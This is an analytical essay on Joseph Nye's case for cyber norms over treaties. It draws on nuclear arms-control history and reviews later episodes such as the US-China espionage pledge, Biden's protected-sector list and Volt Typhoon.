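# Joseph Nye's "The End of Cyber-Anarchy?" and his proposals for a digital order

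## What Nye argued and what he proposed

In early 2022 the American political scientist Joseph Nye published *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* in Foreign Affairs, an American journal of international relations. He argued that states can bring some order to conflict over computer networks without a treaty, through shared norms that gradually become firmer and are backed by deterrence. Nye (1937–2025) taught at Harvard for six decades and developed the idea of "soft power", a country's ability to get what it wants by attraction instead of coercion or payment. According to Harvard Kennedy School, where he was dean from 1995 to 2004, he oversaw policy on nuclear proliferation in the Clinton administration. He later sat on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international panel that drafted such norms.

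"Anarchy" here means that no government stands above the states. Since nobody can enforce a law on all of them, Nye relies heavily on norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave. Norms are not legally binding, though states may later turn them into law. Arms control means agreed limits on possessing, testing, spreading or using weapons, and verification means checking whether a party is keeping such an agreement, for example by inspection. Attribution means finding out who carried out a cyberattack.

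### The sceptics' best example

In December 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Experts from 20 states, including Russia, had agreed the text in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Under one of the norms, a state should not violate its obligations under international law by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure, the systems civilian life depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and finance. That same month, Nye writes, Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid and left roughly 225,000 people without electricity for several hours.

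The timing was even worse than Nye suggests, because the Assembly adopted its resolution on 23 December, according to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), and the blackout happened the same day. According to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a programme on the security of industrial systems, the intruders compromised three regional electricity distributors and opened the breakers at more than 50 substations. The 225,000 were customers, so the number of people affected was probably higher. The groundwork went back to May 2014, when deceptive emails probably gave the intruders their first access. The UN experts first met two months later.

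Nye replies that sceptics misunderstand how norms work. Unanswered violations can weaken a norm, but they do not make it irrelevant. Other states can still hold an offender to a norm it has broken, which makes their response look legitimate and helps them recruit allies. Norms also take time to develop, since states needed about two decades after Hiroshima to reach their first nuclear agreements.

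Almost any evidence can be made to fit this reply, because compliance can be read as a sign that the norm is working and violations as a sign that it is young. A narrower pattern would count against Nye if it lasted for years: nobody calls breaches breaches, states retaliate without appealing to the norm, and allies stay away. By that test, the Ukrainian blackout is a worse case for him than the essay suggests. Nye (2017), in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict*, observed that nobody had flagged and debated the blackout as possibly contrary to the UN report. He added that Russia might claim a peacetime norm did not bind it during its "hybrid war" with Ukraine. He also conceded that nobody can say how long a norm should take to mature, that nothing guarantees it will, and that bitter relations between states could reverse the process. The appeal to patience therefore sets no date by which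 we could judge that it had failed.

### Protecting targets instead of banning weapons

Norms may be fragile, but Nye thinks a binding cyber-arms-control treaty would be extremely difficult to negotiate because nobody could verify it. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is hard to decide which software to count, since whether a line of code is a weapon can depend on what its user intends. In "Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace" (*International Security*, winter 2016/17), Nye gives the example of a program that wipes the contents of a lost device, which an extortionist can also use to threaten someone who has no backup.

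Even if the parties agreed on a definition, Nye argues, confirming that a state had no stockpile would be virtually impossible, and a state that had destroyed its stockpile could soon build another. In *Eight norms for stability in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019), he also wrote that the technology changes so fast that a treaty would quickly become obsolete. The technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger reported that Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union, made a related point at a 2019 conference. Kissinger said that arms control requires both sides to share information and accept inspections, and that such openness is very hard to establish for cyber threats.

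Nye's case against a treaty banning "cyberweapons" seems to depend more on the problem of definition than on verification. A treaty can at least name a physical weapon, whereas a ban on "cyberweapons" would have no clear object. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has very little verification. A state that suspects another of cheating can do little more than report it to the UN Security Council, and the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons despite the convention. Yet Nye treats the convention as a useful precedent, so weak verification cannot by itself make an agreement worthless.

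Nye would therefore apply the taboo to targets rather than tools. States would agree not to attack hospitals or power grids, for example, whatever code they possessed. Such a rule can draw support from the much older taboo against attacking civilians with conventional weapons. During the COVID-19 pandemic, public anger at hospital ransomware attacks, which lock up a victim's data until the victim pays, had already shown how that taboo might extend to cyberattacks. Nye would add confidence-building measures, steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons, such as a promise to help investigate an attack.

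States can check compliance with a rule about targets without inspecting anybody's arsenal, and a blackout is hard to hide. But someone still has to show who caused it, so part of the difficulty shifts from verification to attribution. The rule also barely covers preparation for an attack. Nye accepts that states could hardly forbid one another to plant code for espionage, and before an attack it can be difficult to tell such code from code meant for sabotage. The intruders in the Ukrainian utilities, for example, may have broken no rule about targets until they opened the breakers.

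### Why a state would hold back

Nye gives four reasons why states let norms constrain them: coordination, prudence, reputation and domestic pressure.

Coordination is the easiest to see. The domain name system matches the names people type to the addresses machines use. A state that corrupted it would endanger the network its own economy runs on, and states mostly leave it alone. Nye compares this to the 12-mile limit on territorial waters. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it observes the limit because everyone is better off knowing where territorial waters end.

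Nye illustrates prudence, the fear of setting off something one can't control, mainly with privateering. Eighteenth-century navies routinely used private ships to strengthen their fleets. In the following century governments turned against the practice because the privateers' plundering on the side had become too costly and the privateers were hard to control. Nye imagines governments reaching the same view of the hackers they now use as proxies. He makes the same comparison for companies that want to "hack back" at their attackers, which could start a conflict that no government chose. The parallel is suggestive, but Nye also writes that norms against privateering gained support when the practice was already in economic decline, whereas he says the scale and cost of cyber-incidents were still rising in 2022.

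Nye uses the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of how concern for reputation can restrain states. A government that wants such weapons now has to develop them secretly and illegally, and it faces wide condemnation if the evidence leaks, as the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein did. This makes cheating riskier but does not prevent it, as the Soviet programme showed.

Domestic pressure works more slowly. Norms against slavery, for example, took many decades to develop in Europe and the United States. Nye draws on scholars who describe a life cycle in which campaigners and commissions promote a norm, acceptance reaches a tipping point and spreads, and leaders eventually face serious consequences for rejecting it. He expects something similar with insecure products. Technology companies have tended to build quickly and patch later. If hacked cars or household devices begin to kill people,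 voters may demand laws that make manufacturers liable, and insurers may press for standards before that. He admits that such pressure is likely to be stronger in democracies than in authoritarian states, so it helps least with Russia and China, the rivals that most concern him.

Nye deliberately left good will out of his account of where cyber norms come from. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he restated his argument in a comment attached to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (2022). He wrote that cyber norms would probably evolve slowly, and that they would come from states' self-interest in coordination, reputation and prudence.

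### Deterrence on the model of crime

Self-interest is easier to rely on when an attack would have consequences for the attacker, so deterrence matters. Nye argues that analysts who say deterrence fails in cyberspace are thinking of nuclear deterrence, which aims to prevent a single catastrophic event from ever happening. Cyberattacks are constant; the Pentagon alone was reporting more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day when Nye wrote his *International Security* article. Nobody will eliminate them, but they can be kept within limits, as police do with crime. Police rely on arrests and punishment, but also on patrols and on laws from which people learn what others will not tolerate.

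Deterrence by punishment is the threat to retaliate. It requires identifying the attacker, which takes time and can go wrong. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang. The threat is also weaker when an attack is ambiguous. The US government has said that it may answer a cyberattack with any weapon it chooses, in proportion to the harm, but it is hard to say what response fits an operation such as Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election, which disrupted politics without destroying anything.

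Deterrence by denial means defending so well that an attack is not worth the effort. It applies to any attacker and can turn away criminals and weaker states, but the military and intelligence agencies of a major power will still get through some of the time. The number of things to defend also keeps growing as more devices go online.

Entanglement refers to ties, mostly economic, that cause an attack to hurt the attacker as well as the victim. In Nye's example, the Chinese military urged its government in 2009 to sell some of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out how much the sale would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. Nye expects the same reasoning to discourage a Chinese attack on the American power grid. North Korea has much less to lose because it trades so little with the rest of the world.

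Nye concludes that the three have to work together, and that a threat of punishment combined with good defences can change even a major power's calculations. He doesn't say what level of attack would count as "within limits". Without a figure, or at least a trend to watch, it is difficult to tell whether deterrence is working.

### The proposals

Nye's essay advises the United States, which he calls the glassiest of houses. He argues that the country may be the best at cyberattacks, but its open society and free markets leave it badly exposed to them. His recommendations follow.

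- The United States, China and Russia should each state unilaterally where they will restrain themselves, and set up a process of consultation to contain disputes. Nye's model is the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies limited behaviour at sea that might lead to escalation.
- They might negotiate limits on cyber-espionage, as the American and Chinese presidents did in 2015, and on interference in one another's domestic politics. In a piece for Russia Matters in October 2021 Nye specified that the limits would apply to the extent and type of espionage, not to its existence.
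- When a rival crosses a line, Washington should name the violation and retaliate in a targeted way. Besides public sanctions, it could freeze the bank accounts of some oligarchs or release embarrassing information about them. US Cyber Command's small-scale disruption of adversaries' networks could help, preferably alongside quiet communication.
- Democracies should hold themselves to higher standards on privacy, surveillance and free expression, and back them with trade agreements that give preference to states that meet them.
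- The United States and its partners should help developing countries build their capacity, and should improve international institutions.

Nye's proposals are in some tension over where to draw the lines. He wants the United States to state precisely which norms it will uphold and to admit that it will keep intruding into foreign networks for purposes it considers legitimate. But he is also sympathetic to critics who would focus on the damage done instead of the exact line crossed. He likens their approach to telling the hosts of a drunken party that you will call the police if the noise gets too loud. This is more realistic than demanding silence, but it leaves the hosts unsure how much noise is too much.

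The trade proposal comes from Robert Knake, a cybersecurity expert at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *Weaponizing Digital Trade*, Knake (2020) proposed a "digital trade zone" of democracies with common rules on privacy and cybercrime. Members would trade freely with one another, put tariffs on digital goods from outside, and jointly sanction states that harbour cybercriminals. New members could join once the zone's organisation had assessed them and existing members had approved. Knake wanted the zone to replace the search for common ground with authoritarian governments, which he thought had never made progress.

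Nye adopts the mechanism but not that conclusion. He pictures norms as concentric circles with what Europeans call "variable geometry", in which different groups of states accept different levels of obligation. Democracies and autocracies can both accept norms that serve coordination, such as leaving the domain name system alone, but not norms on free expression. Democracies would adopt those among themselves and admit any state willing and able to meet the standard. The coalition is thus one part of a strategy that also includes bargaining with rivals and deterring them. It should also strengthen deterrence. Nye cites two former Pentagon officials, James Miller and Robert Butler, who argue that allies who support a norm are more likely to join in punishing those who break it.

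For the content of the norms, Nye could point to the commission on which he had served. Its eight norms, in the 2019 report of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, run as follows:

1. No state or non-state actor should intentionally and substantially damage the general availability or integrity of the internet's "public core", or knowingly allow others to do so.
2. None may pursue, support or allow cyber-operations meant to disrupt the technical infrastructure essential to elections, referendums or plebiscites.
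3. None should tamper with products and services in development or production, or allow tampering, if that could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace.
4. None should commandeer the public's devices for botnets (networks of machines that someone controls without their owners' consent) or similar purposes.
5. States should create transparent procedures for deciding whether and when to disclose software flaws that they have discovered, with a presumption in favour of disclosure.
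6. Developers of products on which the stability of cyberspace depends should put security first, take reasonable steps against significant flaws, and fix in good time those that emerge later. Everyone has a duty to share information about flaws.
7. States should enact measures, including laws, to ensure basic "cyber hygiene", the routine precautions that stop simple attacks.
8. Non-state actors should not conduct offensive cyber-operations, and states should prevent such operations and respond if they occur.

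Nye singled out the first two as the most important. The second protects voting machines and voter rolls, which is narrower than the ban on interfering with electoral systems that he described in Foreign Affairs. It would not have stopped Russia from leaking stolen emails in 2016, and in The Strategist Nye acknowledged that it does not prevent all interference of that kind. He hoped to narrow this gap through direct talks with Moscow and Beijing about meddling in domestic politics. By 2022, the main question for him had become how states would carry out the existing norms and whether their behaviour would change, rather than whether the world needed more norms.

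## The nuclear arms control history behind the argument

Nye's confidence that norms would eventually change how states behave in cyberspace came largely from the history of nuclear weapons. He had studied how the superpowers learned to limit them, and he negotiated some of the limits in the late 1970s.

### From the Baruch Plan to the export guidelines

The first attempt at nuclear arms control was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put nuclear energy under UN control. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, rejected the plan as a ploy to preserve the American monopoly, Nye writes in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011).

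Negotiations on a nuclear test ban opened in 1955 and ran into a dispute over verification. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group. In 1958 the superpowers informally stopped testing while talks continued. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA, records that this moratorium lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

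The Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Neither government had full control of events. The cyber-policy scholar Alexander Klimburg describes one incident in Bahney, Reiber and colleagues' *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (2021), a pair of opposed essays. In his account, an American destroyer dropped practice depth charges to bring a Soviet submarine to the surface, but the crew didn't recognise them as practice charges. After an American aircraft dropped flares, someone on the submarine gave the order to fire a nuclear torpedo and withdrew it only at the last moment.

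The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The parties could not agree how to inspect underground tests, so these remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border. The treaty has no international inspectors, but each party may check on the others by its own technical means, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

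Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to open their civilian nuclear facilities to international inspectors, while the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. President Lyndon Johnson had wanted such a treaty since 1963, but first he had to settle a dispute with Moscow over American plans for a shared NATO nuclear force.

Three agreements in the early 1970s dealt with the superpowers' own forces. In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, they promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised launches and to notify each other at once of any unexplained nuclear incident. They signed their first limits on strategic arms at a summit in Moscow in May 1972. A treaty severely restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement froze the number of offensive launchers.

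The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, Nye's model for talks on cyberspace, at their 1972 Moscow summit. It sets rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, such as bans on simulating attacks or shining searchlights on another ship's bridge. The two navies meet every year to review incidents. The agreement doesn't limit the size of either fleet. American officials had pressed for talks in 1968, when a Soviet bomber crashed after buzzing American ships in the Norwegian Sea, but Moscow took up the idea only in 1971, as relations improved. By 1985 the US Navy Secretary was reporting far fewer incidents than in the 1960s, even though both navies had grown.

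India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using materials it had obtained for civilian purposes. From 1977 to 1979, Nye ran President Jimmy Carter's non-proliferation policy. The main worry was reprocessing, which extracts plutonium usable in bombs from spent reactor fuel. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he recalled that the administration first refused to start up a reprocessing plant in South Carolina, because it could hardly ask others to give up what it was doing itself. A nuclear industry executive told Nye he would try to get him fired.

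France had meanwhile agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. In July 1977 Nye showed a senior French official intelligence that Pakistan wanted a bomb, and the official replied, "If this is true, we'll have to change our position." That September in London, 15 supplier states, including the Soviet Union, agreed on guidelines for nuclear exports, which they published in 1978. The Soviet Union had wanted to require buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under inspection, but the Americans gave that up to keep France's support. The restraint slowed Pakistan but didn't stop it, and after losing the French plant Pakistan hurried to enrich uranium instead. In a 2024 Project Syndicate interview, *Joseph S. Nye, Jr., Says More…*, Nye still credited the policy of leaving plutonium in spent fuel as a major reason why nine states have nuclear weapons rather than the dozens some had predicted.

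### The lessons Nye drew

Nye was most interested in how governments revise their view of their own interests when they learn something new, a process he called "nuclear learning". In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), he found different degrees of it in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. The 2011 paper applied the idea to cyberspace.

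Nye argued that beliefs converge before cooperation begins. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he could not sleep for several days after learning the facts about nuclear weapons, until he became convinced that nobody could ever use them. Winston Churchill separately concluded that the hydrogen bomb had changed the foundation of human affairs. The United States and the Soviet Union did not jointly declare until 1985 that a nuclear war must never be fought. Nye saw a possible parallel in Russia, where cybercriminals had begun to attack Russian targets and the authorities were becoming less tolerant of them.

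Learning also comes in jumps, often after a crisis. Shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy gave the speech that prepared the way for the test ban. Nye knew of no comparable crisis in cyberspace, though he thought rivals might also learn restraint by repeatedly responding to each other's actions.

Negotiations move faster on some issues than on others. The superpowers had a crisis hotline by 1963 and were cooperating against proliferation by the mid-1960s, but they didn't limit their own arsenals until 1972. Nye therefore advised governments not to wait for an overall cyber agreement. They could break the broad category of "attacks" into specific actions and deal with those separately.

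Nye also wanted military officers to take part in talks, because armed forces can draw different lessons than their governments do. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, told a civilian adviser that he would strike first if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack. When the adviser objected that this wasn't national policy, LeMay replied that it was his own policy. During the strategic arms talks, Soviet officers complained that the Americans were discussing military secrets in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians, but those contacts helped produce a better-informed generation of officers. Nye thought China's military should take part in cyber talks for the same reason.

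His last lesson was to begin with dangers from third parties. He regarded the test ban as largely an environmental treaty, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was aimed at other countries' weapons, so both superpowers could gain. In cyberspace he would start with criminals and terrorists. This is probably the weakest of the five parallels. Neither superpower wanted more nuclear states, but Nye reported that Russia and China had encouraged "patriotic hackers" while denying responsibility for them, and a group that a government finds useful isn't really a third party.

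### How far the technologies differ

Nye concedes that nuclear and cyber technologies are vastly different. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while malicious code can sit unnoticed in a power grid for a long time and be difficult to trace once someone uses it. Using even a small nuclear weapon crosses a dramatic threshold, but an attacker can inflict cyber damage in small amounts. Nye also does not consider cyberattacks an existential threat. He cites the analyst Martin Libicki's view that losing computer networks could return us to the economy of the 1990s, while a major nuclear war could return us to the Stone Age. Private firms own most of the internet, and even the military sends about 90 percent of its telephone and internet traffic over civilian networks. Terrorists would struggle to obtain nuclear material, but renting a botnet is easy and cheap.

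These differences weaken some of the lessons more than Nye allows. Fear drove much of the nuclear learning, and cyberattacks that each do limited damage may never frighten two leaders at once, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Nye sees a compensating advantage, since constant cyberattacks provide evidence about what works. Nuclear strategists had almost no such evidence. The Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven once told a general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." But governments seem likelier to learn from these attacks how to defend themselves than why they should hold back.

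The Harvard security scholar Steven Miller cites Nye's paper but is more sceptical of the analogy. In *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?* (2017), he points out that nuclear technology arrived as a weapon held by one government and only later found civilian uses, whereas computer networks spread through civilian life first. Building a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, so suppliers can control who gets these materials and inspectors can monitor the plants that handle them. Cyber technology has no comparable material to control and has already spread, so Miller concludes that the non-proliferation experience "holds little relevance for cyber". He also thinks cyber involves too many actors and too few countable objects for conventional arms control.

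Miller's objection is strongest against a non-proliferation treaty for code, which Nye does not propose. Nye draws on how states learned to control nuclear arms, and Miller leaves room for the hotlines, consultations and other confidence-building measures that Nye recommends. Still, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of the two successes Nye bases his comparison on. If it succeeded largely because uranium and plutonium are scarce, its success is little evidence that norms will take hold where nothing is scarce.

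The naval agreement looks like a better fit because it governs conduct rather than weapons. Benjamin Bahney, Jonathan Reiber and Brandon Williams, who wrote the opposing half of the 2021 pair, reject it too. They argue that cyberspace has no high seas, because every operation takes place on somebody's network in some state's territory, and that two intruders who meet there are unlikely to cause a deadly collision. They add that the agreement depended on a thaw between the superpowers that had no equivalent in 2021. Klimburg replies that a cyber version could name forbidden effects without defining a weapon. For instance, the rule against simulated attacks might cover code left in a power grid if the code has no plausible use for espionage. His reply deals well with the problem of definition but doesn't answer the point about the thaw.

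### Binding treaties as evidence for voluntary norms

In Foreign Affairs, Nye credits two decades of learning with producing two agreements, both of them binding treaties. The cyber norms he proposes are voluntary. He wrote in 2011 that atmospheric nuclear tests were easy to verify, but he believes a cyber treaty could not be verified at all. The superpowers tried both voluntary and binding limits on nuclear testing. Their informal moratorium collapsed after less than three years, but neither has tested in the atmosphere since the test ban treaty.

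Part of the test ban supports Nye's argument. The ban did not limit the weapons themselves but prohibited an act that others could detect, much as Nye would protect hospitals and power grids without counting anyone's software. This is evidence for banning acts that others can detect, but it doesn't show that a voluntary promise would have been enough.

Nye's best reply is the norm against using nuclear weapons, which developed gradually from prudence, without a treaty. In his 2017 paper on normative restraints, he recalls that the American military regarded tactical nuclear weapons as normal in the decade after Hiroshima. President Dwight Eisenhower's most senior military adviser twice urged him to use them, in 1954 to defend Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam and in 1955 to defend islands near Taiwan. Eisenhower refused, partly because he feared unintended consequences. He also refused to promise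 not to use them first, because he needed the threat to deter larger Soviet conventional forces.

The norm against using nuclear weapons is a strong example of voluntary restraint, but it depends on a clear threshold, which Nye says cyberspace lacks. Everyone would know if a state broke it, and a single violation would be a world event, whereas states frequently break cyber norms in small ways.

Nye also mentions two arrangements that began as voluntary measures and gained members and authority: the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts missile exports, and the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members help intercept illicit weapons shipments. He could have added the export guidelines he negotiated in London, which were not a treaty either. These cases show that voluntary rules can last and even draw in rivals. But they mostly restrict what states sell or ship to others.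 To follow a cyber norm, a state must give up attacks of its own that it finds useful, which is much harder.

Voluntary norms may also come first, with law following. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes cyber norms as a potential precursor to customary international law, the binding rules that emerge from what states consistently do, which states might codify years later. Nye makes a more modest claim in *Is Cyber Arms Control Possible?* (China-US Focus, 2016). He writes that arms control modelled on the nuclear treaties would fail in cyberspace, and that the agreements of 1963 and 1968 matter because they "started a process". On that reading, the treaties show that bitter rivals can begin to cooperate, though whether they can do so without binding commitments is a separate question.

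### When the two decades began

The nuclear half of Nye's comparison has an obvious starting date, the bombing of Hiroshima. The test ban came 18 years later and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years later, so "two decades" is a fair summary. Cyberspace has no equally obvious starting date, and Nye used more than one. In 2011 he counted from the World Wide Web, then about two decades old, and asked whether cyber cooperation might be approaching the point that nuclear cooperation had reached in the 1960s. In 2017 he counted from the late 1990s and judged that cyber cooperation was then at about the two-decade mark. Counting from ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, which dates from 1969, would have put that mark in 1989, and counting from the first computer viruses, which he dates to 1983, would have put it in 2003.

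Nye's own analogy further complicates the timeline. In 2011 he compared the explosive growth of the Web to the arrival of the hydrogen bomb, because each transformed the scale of the danger. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the test ban followed less than 11 years later. By that analogy, cyber cooperation should have taken about a decade.

Nye can reasonably defend the later date. A few researchers sharing a network in the 1970s posed no international security problem, and the danger became serious only when economies and armed forces came to depend on the internet. He could add that he never presented the two decades as a law, and that he warned against taking historical analogies too literally. Nuclear diplomacy also had setbacks, such as the collapse of the testing moratorium only two years before the test ban. In *Controlling cyber conflict* (The Strategist,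 2017), written a month after the UN's cyber experts failed to agree on a report, Nye similarly argued that the failure need not end the process.

The comparison is thus a good reason not to give up on a norm after a few bad years, but we can't tell from one case how long the next should take. Nye also could not yet test the comparison this far in 2017. If the late 1990s correspond to 1945, the mid-2020s correspond to the early 1970s. By then the superpowers had signed the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the naval agreement and their first limits on strategic arms. Even counting from Nye's later starting date, the newness of cyber norms no longer explains much of their weakness.

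## How the proposals have fared in cyberspace

Nye never expected a single instrument to restrain states in cyberspace. His 2017 paper on normative restraints lays out nine places where restraint might develop, in a grid that sorts arrangements by their formality and the number of states taking part.

| | Agreements | State practice | Norms and codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | ICANN, the non-profit that runs the domain name system | Routing practices and traffic exchanges between networks | UN expert groups |
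| Several states | Budapest Convention, a European-led treaty on cybercrime | Groups of like-minded states | G20, regional organisations |
| Two states | US–China pledge on commercial cyber-espionage | Entanglement and self-restraint | Confidence-building measures, US–Russia hotline |

Nye thought progress might require work in many of the grid's nine cells at once, and that success in one could help another. The grid uses "agreement" loosely, covering both the Budapest Convention, a binding treaty, and the US–China pledge, which is only a political promise. Still, it is useful for sorting what has happened since. The pledge belongs in the two-state row, as does a list of protected sectors that President Joe Biden gave Russia in 2021. Coalitions belong in the middle row and the UN's work in the top row.

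### The pledge against commercial espionage

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" commercial cyber-espionage, which is state-backed hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of companies. Both remained free to spy for national security, and the pledge had no inspections or penalties. It did lead to regular talks, with two meetings by June 2016 and a hotline running by August, as Segal reported in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*.

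The pledge also spread, much as Nye hoped norms would. China made a similar deal with Britain a month later, and in November 2015 the G20, which includes Russia, accepted the same norm. As recently as 2014, when the United States first pressed the point, few other countries would have recognised a difference between spying for the state and spying for particular companies, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016).

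The best-known evidence on whether China kept its word comes from FireEye, an American security company. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Since early 2013 these groups had broken into victims' networks 262 times, 182 of them in the United States. Segal reports a fall from 60 intrusions a month in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. These monthly figures seem to count intrusions in progress, since they must add up to far more than 262. American intelligence chiefs also reported a decline, and FireEye had no commercial reason to invent one. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, which executives blamed on the drop in Chinese hacking.

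The fall was probably real, but most of it happened before the pledge. The monthly figure peaked at just over 70 in September 2013 and had fallen to 10 by the beginning of September 2015. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014. It also noticed a drop just before Xi's visit to Washington, and thought China might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity. The approaching summit may have had some effect, but it can hardly explain the decline over the previous year.

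Other causes fit the dates better. In May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking. In the weeks before the summit, the Obama administration hinted at sanctions. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, credited both, along with embarrassment over a 2013 report that had exposed the officers' unit, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016).

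Other observers attributed the decline to Chinese politics. Xi was cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain, and some of the commercial hacking may have been moonlighting. American prosecutors alleged that a state-owned company had hired the army unit to build it a secret database. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the agreement because it wanted to modernise its army and reduce corruption. The anti-corruption drive began early enough to explain the decline, but the army's big reorganisation of its cyber forces came only on 31 December 2015, when the count was already low.

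If the outcome was mainly due to the indictments and the threat of sanctions, the episode supports Nye's case for deterrence more than his case for norms.

Another problem with using FireEye's count to judge compliance is that it includes every intrusion the firm could see, whatever the motive, while the pledge covers only theft for commercial advantage. FireEye concedes that such theft is hard to separate from other intrusions, because stolen navigation technology, for example, could serve an army or a company. Hackers who became harder to detect would also drop out of the count, even if they stole as much as before. Others may have moved on to different victims. Segal cites the Russian security company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016.

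In Foreign Affairs, Nye reported that, according to private security companies, China kept the pledge for only "a year or so". It then went back to hacking American companies, as economic relations worsened and the two countries raised tariffs on each other. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies, and the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the campaign violated China's commitment. Britain also condemned it. Both governments did what Nye says norms allow them to do, much more clearly than governments had after the Ukrainian blackout.

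It does not seem to have ended the theft. Recorded Future (2023), another American security company, says Chinese economic espionage has evolved as part of a wider shift towards stealth, in which hackers leave less evidence and hide behind anonymising networks. It lists public exposure by Western governments among the likely causes, so the naming and shaming that Nye recommends may have led Chinese hackers to hide their activity better.

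### The list of 16 sectors

At a summit in Geneva in June 2021, President Joe Biden gave President Vladimir Putin a list of 16 areas of critical infrastructure, including energy, health care, financial services and communications, and said they should be "off limits to attack, period". The list applied Nye's idea of protecting targets instead of banning weapons. Biden also asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware took out Russian pipelines. The month before, a gang that Biden said was in Russia had forced the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast to shut down.

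Nye worried that naming what was protected might imply that everything else was fair game, and that criminals in Russia would carry on regardless. The list was arguably also too broad. Its 16 sectors are those that Washington officially designates as critical, and they include government buildings, the defence industry, and commercial property such as hotels and shopping centres. The list therefore covers most of the economy and gives Moscow little indication of which attacks Washington would answer most forcefully.

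Nye was right about the criminals. In July 2021 the REvil gang hit up to 1,500 businesses through software made by the company Kaseya. American pressure briefly seemed to work. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested several REvil members and said it had acted at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended. In February 2024 another gang paralysed Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical bills, even though health care had been on Biden's list of off-limits targets.

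Some governments have instead restricted what victims can do. Britain will ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, according to *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). The ban works somewhat like deterrence by denial, since it removes what the attacker hopes to gain, and it does not depend on Moscow's goodwill.

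China, which was not part of the Geneva conversation, presents a harder problem for rules about targets. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, began entering infrastructure networks on Guam and the American mainland in mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The United States and its closest intelligence partners issued a warning alongside Microsoft's report.

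The American response continued much as Nye would have advised. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked devices that the group had used. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen found the group had adapted by relying more on short-lived chains of hijacked routers and other devices. It can assemble a new chain in less than two minutes and takes chains apart every day, so the FBI has no standing network to shut down. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims, including organisations in water, energy, rail, aviation and the emergency services. Unnamed sources in DiMolfetta (2026), *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, say that Energy Department facilities are among those affected.

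Whether China has broken the UN norm of 2015 depends on how strictly one reads it. The norm forbids states from damaging critical infrastructure or impairing its operation, but these reports describe access rather than damage. Paul Meyer (2026), an adviser to the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, takes the stricter view in *Global Cyber Security*. He cites malware that states have planted in adversaries' power grids, transport controls and water systems as evidence that they have often ignored the norms.

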